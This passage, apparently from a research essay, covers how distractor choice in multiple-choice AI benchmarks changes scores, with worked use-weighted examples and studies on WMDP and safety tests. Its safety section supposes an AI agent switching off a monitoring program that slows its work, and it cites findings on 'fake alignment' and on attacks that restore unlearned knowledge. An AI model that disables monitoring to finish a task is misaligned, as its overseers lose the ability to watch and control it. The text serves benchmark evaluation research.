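Matchers make mistakes, and the reference answer can also cause grading errors. *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (2026), a study of video benchmarks, graded free answers against the text of the correct option. A system that identifies the right event but describes it differently can lose credit, which lowers its free-answer score and exaggerates how much the options help. Random variation in grading was a smaller problem. Regrading the same answers changed a benchmark's average by at most 0.7 points on a 100-point scale.

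Two matchers may also share the same errors. In *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026), GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 mini agreed on 96.6% of free answers, but both come from OpenAI, and they could agree and still be wrong. Chandak and colleagues' comparison with human graders is stronger evidence, though they didn't test whether a model could get undeserved credit from the matcher by giving vague answers or several at once. As a safeguard, they suggest also reporting multiple-choice scores and being suspicious of a model that does well only on answer matching.

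A more serious limit is that many questions don't work without their options. "Which of the following is correct?" becomes meaningless, and other questions have several good answers. To prepare MMLU-Pro for their study, Chandak and colleagues had a model rate how answerable each question was on its own, and kept about 5,500 of 12,000. Human graders then accepted 493 of a sample of 800. Law, psychology and history lost the most questions, while subjects with numerical answers lost fewer. The new test therefore covers a narrower range of knowledge. Unless a comparison uses the same questions in both formats, part of any change in a model's score or rank may come from the change in subjects.

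Translations, summaries and proofs need other kinds of grading, because no single reference answer covers all the good responses. Some real tasks also require a model to choose between options, such as which of two answers is better or which search result to show first. Balepur and colleagues consider multiple choice a suitable test of those abilities and of reading comprehension.

The format may make little difference when the goal is only to rank models. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) gave six models the same 150 questions about the news with five options and with none. Scores fell without the options, by about 15% for GPT-5, but the ranking stayed the same. Six models is a small sample, though, and Chandak and colleagues found that the ranking changed when they compared 17.

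### Repairing multiple choice instead

Balepur and colleagues agree that benchmarks use multiple choice too often, but they argue in the same 2025 critique that methods from educational testing can fix the format where it is appropriate. Their advice includes following the checklists that exam writers use and having the same source write the correct and wrong answers. People wrote HellaSwag's correct answers and a model wrote the wrong ones, which may explain why the two are so easy to tell apart. Balepur and colleagues also recommend pairs of questions that share the same options, like those about the sun and rain, to detect models that ignore the question.

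Evaluators could also change the scoring. They could let a model skip questions and deduct points for wrong answers, have it rate its confidence in each option, or have it eliminate options until it can't confidently rule out any more. Penalties discourage blind guessing but, like the correction for guessing, still reward a model for ruling out easy distractors. Confidence ratings and eliminations give evaluators more information about the model's knowledge of each option.

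Item response theory, a family of statistical models from exam research, can help find faulty items. A common version gives the probability of a correct answer as

1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination, or how sharply success rises with ability. An item that only the best model gets right and an item that only the worst model gets right have the same success rate. The first has a high a and is worth keeping. The second has a negative a, which suggests a wrong key or a second correct answer. The method needs results from many models, and it won't flag a clue that strong models use more often than weak ones, since that clue also makes success rise with measured ability.

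These repairs can remove clues and faulty items, but they can't stop a model from working backwards from the options or picking the one nearest to its own wrong result. The objection that choosing an answer is a different task from producing one therefore remains. Balepur and colleagues accept this objection for tests of knowledge and generation. For those tests they recommend short free answers, much as Chandak and colleagues do, or multiple choice with a written justification. A model might choose "fuel" when asked what heat, light and sound are forms of, and then explain that all three are forms of energy. The explanation would show knowledge that can't be seen from the choice alone. But it has to be graded, and a model grader can make mistakes, just as a matcher can.

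## Which wrong answers give a realistic estimate

A test that keeps its answer options needs a rule for choosing the wrong ones. The easiest wrong answers produce the highest score and the hardest produce the lowest, but neither score is necessarily realistic, because a model may rarely face either kind in practice. A realistic score weights each wrong answer by how often the model would have to choose between it and the right answer in the use that the score is meant to predict.

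### The use-weighted score

Take a question with one distractor. As before, a(w) is the probability that the model answers correctly when the distractor is w. Let u(w) be the share of cases, in the intended use, in which w is the wrong answer the model has to reject. These shares add up to 1, and

use-weighted score = Σ u(w) × a(w)

where the sum runs over all the wrong answers that come up in that use. The score for a whole test is the average over its questions.

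Suppose two students disagree about what causes scurvy, and their teacher asks a model which of them is right. The table gives invented figures for four wrong answers, along with how common each might be among students and on a web forum.

| Wrong answer | Model's accuracy against it | Share among students | Share on the forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thunderstorm | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| A mosquito bite | 95% | 10% | 30% |
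| A lack of iron | 80% | 50% | 15% |
| A lack of vitamin D | 60% | 40% | 5% |

With the least similar distractor, the model scores 100%. With one drawn at random from the four, it averages 84%, and with the hardest it scores 60%. The realistic figure for the teacher is

0.10 × 95% + 0.50 × 80% + 0.40 × 60% = 73.5%

Random distractors overstate the model's accuracy here because students never give wrong answers such as blaming a thunderstorm. On the forum, half of the wrong answers are jokes of that kind and the use-weighted score is 93.5%, so random distractors understate the model's accuracy there.

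Which model ranks higher can also depend on the use. A second model with accuracies of 98%, 90%, 75% and 75% would score higher than the first model for the teacher (76.5%) but lower on the forum (91%).

A weighted average lies between its smallest and largest terms. So if the upper-bound argument holds and the pool covers the wrong answers that come up in practice, the use-weighted score lies between the score with the hardest distractors and the score with the least similar ones.

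In some uses, the model has to choose the right answer over many wrong ones at once, as when a search engine ranks the right result above thousands of others. The formula still works if w stands for a set of wrong answers and a(w) for the probability that the model prefers the right answer to all of them. If people will ask the model questions without giving it answers to choose from, answer matching measures its accuracy in that use directly, without estimated weights.

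### How examiners judge distractors

In education, students' mistakes are the obvious source of realistic distractors. *FoundationalASSIST* (2026), a dataset of students' answers, gives the example of ½ + ⅓. Many students answer ⅖ because they add the top numbers and the bottom numbers separately. The answer ⅕ is also wrong, but no common mistake leads to it. In *Multiple-Choice Item Distractor Development Using Topic Modeling Approaches*, Shin, Guo and Gierl systematically extracted misconceptions from students' written answers and built distractors from them.

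After an exam, examiners can check whether at least 5% of test-takers chose each distractor and whether it drew more weak test-takers than strong ones. *An assessment of functioning and non-functioning distractors in multiple-choice questions* applied both criteria to 1,542 distractors that teachers had written for nursing exams in Hong Kong, comparing the top and bottom 27% of examinees for the second. Only 52.2% of the distractors met both criteria, and about one item in eight had no working distractor. The paper also cites *How Many Options is Enough for a Multiple-Choice Test Item?* (Haladyna and Downing, 1993), which found that over 38% of the distractors on four tests were each chosen by fewer than 5% of students.

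Items with more working distractors tend to separate strong and weak students better. *Evaluating single-best-answer questions in dental materials education* found a correlation of 0.53 between the number of working distractors and how well an item separated students, across 691 items. Some of this correlation comes from difficulty alone, because an item that nearly everyone answers correctly can't have several popular distractors or separate students well.

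The 5% rule therefore depends on who takes the test. If 95% of test-takers answer an item correctly, at most one distractor can reach 5%. *Rarely selected distractors in high stakes medical multiple-choice examinations* found that 68.3% of distractors were chosen by fewer than 5% of test-takers and 31.5% by fewer than 1%, and that easier items had more of these rarely chosen distractors. A benchmark builder who applied the rule to a leading model's answers might reject nearly every distractor. Pooling answers from weaker and stronger models would help, as would calculating each distractor's share of the wrong answers alone. Those shares also estimate the weights u(w) if the test-takers resemble the people whose mistakes the model will face.

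In *Determining the degree of randomness in multiple-choice question distractors*, Diener, Frick and Kriek (2026) used entropy to measure how evenly wrong answers are spread across distractors. When 16 of 20 students get a five-option item wrong, the entropy of their wrong answers is 0.26 if they all choose the same distractor and 1.86 if they divide equally among the four.

On a standard mechanics test, Diener and colleagues found that in the items where students' wrong answers were most concentrated, most of those answers went to the option that matched a misconception known from student interviews. A two-option version of such an item, pairing the correct answer with that distractor, would come close to the use-weighted score for students. A version with any other distractor could be far too easy.

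Exam data are limited as a source of weights because students could only choose among the distractors on the page. If the examiner overlooked a common mistake, its share will be zero.

### Whether models make the same mistakes as students

Student data take time to collect, and most benchmarks have none. If language models made the same mistakes as students, builders could use the models' errors to estimate the weights. Studies published in 2025 suggest that models' mistakes do resemble students' mistakes, but not closely enough for this.

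Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025), in *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, tested models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on 3,202 four-option questions that students had also answered. With joint scoring, when a model answered wrongly, it picked the students' most common wrong answer 49% to 59% of the time, compared with 33% for a random choice among the three distractors. With separate scoring, the range was only 39% to 44%.

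Model size had little effect on how often a model's mistakes matched the students' most common wrong answer. The smallest Qwen model chose that answer in 52% of its 1,781 mistakes, and the largest did so in 59% of its 435. Liu and colleagues suggest using small models as a cheap source of wrong answers that students are likely to choose.

They also compared the probabilities that models assigned to the distractors with the shares of students who chose them. For models with at least 7 billion parameters, the correlations were 0.28 to 0.37 with joint scoring and 0.13 to 0.18 with separate scoring. A benchmark builder who needs weights needs the student shares, and with correlations this low, model probabilities give only rough estimates of them.

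In *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025) ran a stricter test by trying to predict how students had divided their answers on 1,053 items from US school assessments and Cambridge English exams. They compared their predictions with a baseline that gave the correct answer the same probability on every item in a set and split the rest equally among the distractors. This baseline had no information about which distractors were tempting.

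Of 18 models, only a few very large ones significantly beat the baseline, and only on one set of English reading items. This was a best case because Säuberli and colleagues had adjusted each model's confidence to fit the same student data. They advise against using models in place of students to try out exam questions, at least without further training.

Training a model on students' choices makes it slightly better at predicting which wrong answers students will choose. In *Generating Plausible Distractors for Multiple-Choice Questions via Student Choice Prediction*, Lee, Kim and Jo (2025) asked models which of two distractors more students had chosen, using questions from a Korean online platform for computer science. GPT-4o was right 64% of the time and a much smaller model that they trained for the task 67.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. They report that the trained model did about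 as well as two professors, so predicting students' mistakes is hard for experts too.

Models also have trouble writing the mistakes that students make. *Learning to Make MISTAKEs* (2025) had a model infer a possible misconception and then answer as a student who held it. This raised the share of generated wrong answers that matched real distractors (precision) from 22.6% to 37.1%, so most still did not match. In *Human-Edited Generative AI-Assisted Multiple-Choice Questions in Postgraduate Family Medicine*, 17 of 30 AI-assisted items had at least three distractors that failed the examiners' test, compared with 13 of 30 items written by educators, but this difference could be due to chance.

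Models may be less likely to choose wrong answers written by people than those written by other models. *Before Words, Beyond Speech* (2026), a test of social reasoning about young children, has 896 questions with one distractor from an expert and two from the model Qwen3-VL-32B. When 17 models answered wrongly, they chose the expert's distractor 22.1% of the time, compared with the 33.3% expected from an even split. The figure was 21.0% for Qwen models and 22.9% for the others, so a preference for their own family's style doesn't fully explain the result. But the analysis didn't establish that every model-written option was wrong, and models may have chosen some of those options because they were also correct.

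A test that uses students' mistakes as its wrong answers can therefore be realistic for a model that helps teachers but too easy for a model that checks other models' work.

### Near misses from models and from search

For a model that checks other models' answers, the realistic distractors are the wrong answers those models give. A benchmark builder can collect them by asking several models each question without options, and can weight each wrong answer by how often the models give it. As with *FaVIQ*, some of the collected answers may be valid, so people still have to check them.

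A distractor's strength also depends on the answer it is compared with. *Chronologic* (2026), which tests how well models represent the past, used the same distractors in two tests on 346 questions. In the first, a model had to give the correct answer a higher probability than the distractors. In the second, the model wrote its own answer and a judge compared it with the distractors. Distractors that people had written or taken from other historical sources were challenging in the first test but not particularly strong in the second, so the first test alone would have overstated how hard they are for a model that answers freely.

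In search, the realistic distractors are near misses, the wrong results that rank close to the right one. *It Takes Two to Probe, Thousands to Retrieve* (Beňová, Gregor and Šimko, 2026) compares these near misses with distractors that benchmark builders made by hand. It uses SVO-Probes, a test in which a model has to choose the picture that matches a caption over one with a different subject, verb or object. For the caption "A person walks down a road towards a motorcycle", the wrong picture shows a different object.

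Beňová and colleagues had six models search the benchmark's 13,285 pictures for matches to 100 captions. People judged every picture in each model's top ten, and the wrong ones became the near misses. The researchers then measured how often each model scored the right picture above a wrong one, changing only where the wrong pictures came from. The table shows the results for three of the models.

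| Source of the wrong pictures | CLIP | SigLIP2 | Qwen3-VL-Embed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 95.6% | 98.3% | 99.3% |
| Made by hand | 86.7% | 89.5% | 95.1% |
| Other models' near misses | 77.4% | 79.5% | 85.4% |
| The model's own near misses | 23.3% | 37.3% | 40.4% |
| All near misses together | 62.1% | 71.1% | 78.8% |

The hand-made distractors were harder than random ones but easier than other models' near misses. This second difference was significant for all six models, whether they searched for pictures or captions.

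A model scores low against its own near misses partly because a wrong picture gets into that group only if the model rated it highly. Beňová and colleagues treat this score as a lower reference point. The score against other models' near misses tends to be high because it leaves out every picture that the model itself placed in its top ten. For CLIP, those are the pictures someone searching with it would see. The score against all near misses together is probably the closest of the five to realistic search, although it depends on which six models were included.

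Random pictures are easy to rule out, but enough of them can make a test as hard as a few near misses do. On the captions with enough near misses to compare, ranking the right picture first was about as hard against ten near misses from other models as against 200 to 430 random pictures. The right picture beat all ten near misses for 45% to 60% of the captions. If the model won each comparison 80% of the time and the comparisons were independent, it would win all ten only 11% of the time. The failures must therefore have been concentrated on certain captions, so we can't calculate a search score by multiplying the scores against one wrong picture at a time.

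The order reversed on SugarCrepe, a caption test that Hsieh and colleagues had filtered to remove clues in the text. CLIP preferred the right caption to hand-made distractors 93.8% of the time and to other models' near misses 97.4% of the time. The filtering may explain the reversal, but the two benchmarks also differ in other ways. SugarCrepe's distractors are captions instead of pictures, each picture has five right captions, and a language model judged the near misses. Hand-made distractors can be easier or harder than those that come up in search, so a benchmark's builder has to measure which.

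Passing the small test also didn't predict success in search. On SVO-Probes, when a model had chosen the right answer over every hand-made distractor for a query, its top search result was right 52% to 91% of the time, depending on the model. When it hadn't, the top result was right 53% to 86% of the time. Beňová and colleagues found no significant association for any model, but each model had failed the small test on only 14 to 35 queries, so the study could have missed a moderate association.

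Near misses need careful checking because many of them are correct answers. By the benchmark's labels, the models' top result was correct for only 6% to 21% of the queries, but people judged it correct for 54% to 90%. A test builder who used the highest-ranked unlabelled pictures as wrong answers would therefore have included many that were correct.

### When an inflated score overstates danger

On most benchmarks, an inflated score makes a model look more capable than it is. It may also make the model look safer, depending on what the test measures.

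WMDP-Bio has 1,273 four-option biology questions whose answers could indicate whether a model has knowledge relevant to biological weapons. The questions cover harmless facts as proxies for dangerous ones. Developers use the test to check whether they have kept such knowledge out of a model, so they want a low score. Wrong answers that are easy to rule out raise the score and make the model look more dangerous than it is.

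In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used the test on models they had trained from scratch, some of them with biology texts related to such threats filtered out of the training data. They found that always picking the longest option scored 46%. Three larger models scored 50% to 55% when given the options without the questions, and all three got the same 405 questions right, about a third of the test. O'Brien and colleagues classed these as open to shortcuts and the other 868 as robust.

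| Training data | All questions | Guessable questions | Robust questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Weaker filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |
| Stronger filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |

After correction for guessing, the unfiltered model scored 37% on the whole test and 24% on the robust questions. If the robust questions give the better estimate, the whole test overstated the model's knowledge by about half. Filtering also seems to work better when measured on the whole test, where the stronger filter lowered the raw score by 13 points, compared with 8.5 on the robust questions.

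Shortcuts probably don't account for the whole difference. The stronger filter lowered the score on the guessable questions by 24 points, so answering them took some familiarity with biology. The three larger models may have worked out what some questions were asking from the options, as Balepur and colleagues found with other benchmarks. If so, removing those questions could make the test harder as well as less guessable.

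O'Brien and colleagues also made a 1,076-question version that scores each answer separately, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. On the robust multiple-choice questions, the same models scored about 9 points above chance. They may have gained those points by comparing the options, though separate scoring can also miss knowledge that a model has.

Another experiment by O'Brien and colleagues suggests that a score on this test can rise without any gain in knowledge. They trained models on biology texts that a language model had rewritten to be false, expecting this to suppress the dangerous knowledge further. Instead, it often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that the false texts made the models familiar enough with biological language to use clues in the answer options.

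*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) raises a similar suspicion about WMDP-Cyber, the corresponding test for hacking. After researchers removed knowledge from a model, an attack meant to restore it raised accuracy on 21 of the 28 questions they examined. The correct answer was the longest option in 11 of those 21 questions (52%), compared with one of the other seven (14%). With so few questions, this is only weak evidence.

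If a test overstates the danger, a developer might withhold a harmless model or give up on a filter that works. But on a test of dangerous knowledge, easy distractors are at least more likely to overstate the danger than to miss it. If a model scores near chance even against dissimilar distractors, it almost certainly lacks the knowledge. A score near chance against very hard distractors is less reassuring, because the model might still know enough to help someone who doesn't need such fine distinctions.

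### When an inflated score overstates safety

On a test of safe choices, a high score suggests that the model is safe, so wrong answers that are too easy to reject can make an unsafe model look safe. Suppose a test asks what an AI agent should do when a monitoring program slows down its work. Nearly any model will choose the safe option if the unsafe one is to destroy the company's servers. An unsafe option such as switching off the monitoring until the job is finished gives better evidence of what the model would do.

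Small differences in accuracy can hide large differences in risk. Suppose a model makes the safe choice 99% of the time against absurd alternatives and 80% of the time against tempting ones. If 70% of the unsafe actions available to it in practice are tempting, its use-weighted score is

0.30 × 99% + 0.70 × 80% = 85.7%

It would then choose unsafely in about 14% of cases, 14 times as often as the test with absurd alternatives suggested.

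Even when unsafe options are easy to rule out, models can score poorly. *Fake Alignment* (Wang, Teng and colleagues, 2023) tested 14 models on topics such as privacy and fairness, using both open-ended questions and a choice between safe and unsafe responses. The researchers had checked by hand that the options were clearly different, but nearly every model looked less safe on the multiple-choice version. Baichuan2-13B scored 100% on the open-ended questions and 45.3% on the multiple-choice ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the best model, scored 100% and 96%.

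Wang and colleagues concluded that some models had memorised how a safe answer sounds without learning to recognise one. They supported this by training two of the models on the safe answers to the same questions. Both then scored 100% on free answers, but on multiple choice one rose only from 17% to 29% and the other fell from 11% to 7%.

The scoring may have widened the gap. A model got credit only if it chose the safe response in every order of the options, so one that always picked the first option would score zero. The same models averaged 76% on multiple-choice science questions, which shows that they could handle the format, but the paper describes requiring the right choice in every order only for the safety questions.

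These models are long out of date, but the study shows that the format can change whether a model is judged safe, and that multiple choice doesn't always make a model look safer. The study didn't vary how tempting the unsafe options were, so it doesn't show how much easy distractors inflate safety scores. Measuring that would take an experiment that keeps the situations and safe options fixed and changes only the unsafe ones.

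### What a benchmark report should state

Builders rarely know the weights for every use, but they can publish enough for readers to apply their own. A report should first explain how the builder chose the distractors, in more detail than "plausible wrong answers". Readers need to know where the candidates came from, which model or person selected them and by what rule, whether any of the tested models took part, and what use the distractors are meant to represent.

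The report should then give each model's score with an easy set of distractors and with a hard set, keeping the questions, the number of options and the scoring method the same. A reader who expects hard wrong answers in a share h of cases can combine the two:

estimated score = (1 − h) × easy score + h × hard score

If a model scores 98% with the easy set and 70% with the hard one, and h is 30%, the estimate is 89.6%. If the scores are 98% and 95%, the weights hardly matter. Comparing models on both sets can also show whether their ranking depends on the distractors.

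The report should also give a choices-only baseline beside the chance rate. It should name the model that produced the baseline and say whether it was specially trained, since that can raise the baseline considerably. If the baseline is high, the builder can add a separate score for the items that models couldn't guess, as O'Brien and colleagues did.

Finally, the report should state how many items subject experts found to have a second correct answer. The easy and hard sets need separate checks, since plausible distractors are more likely to be correct. Balepur and colleagues found in *BenchMarker* that faulty items can also change the ranking of models with similar scores.

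The report should also state how many items were checked. If experts examine 200 randomly chosen items and find 15 with a second correct answer, the estimated rate is 7.5%, with a margin of error of nearly 4 percentage points. If they find none, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%.
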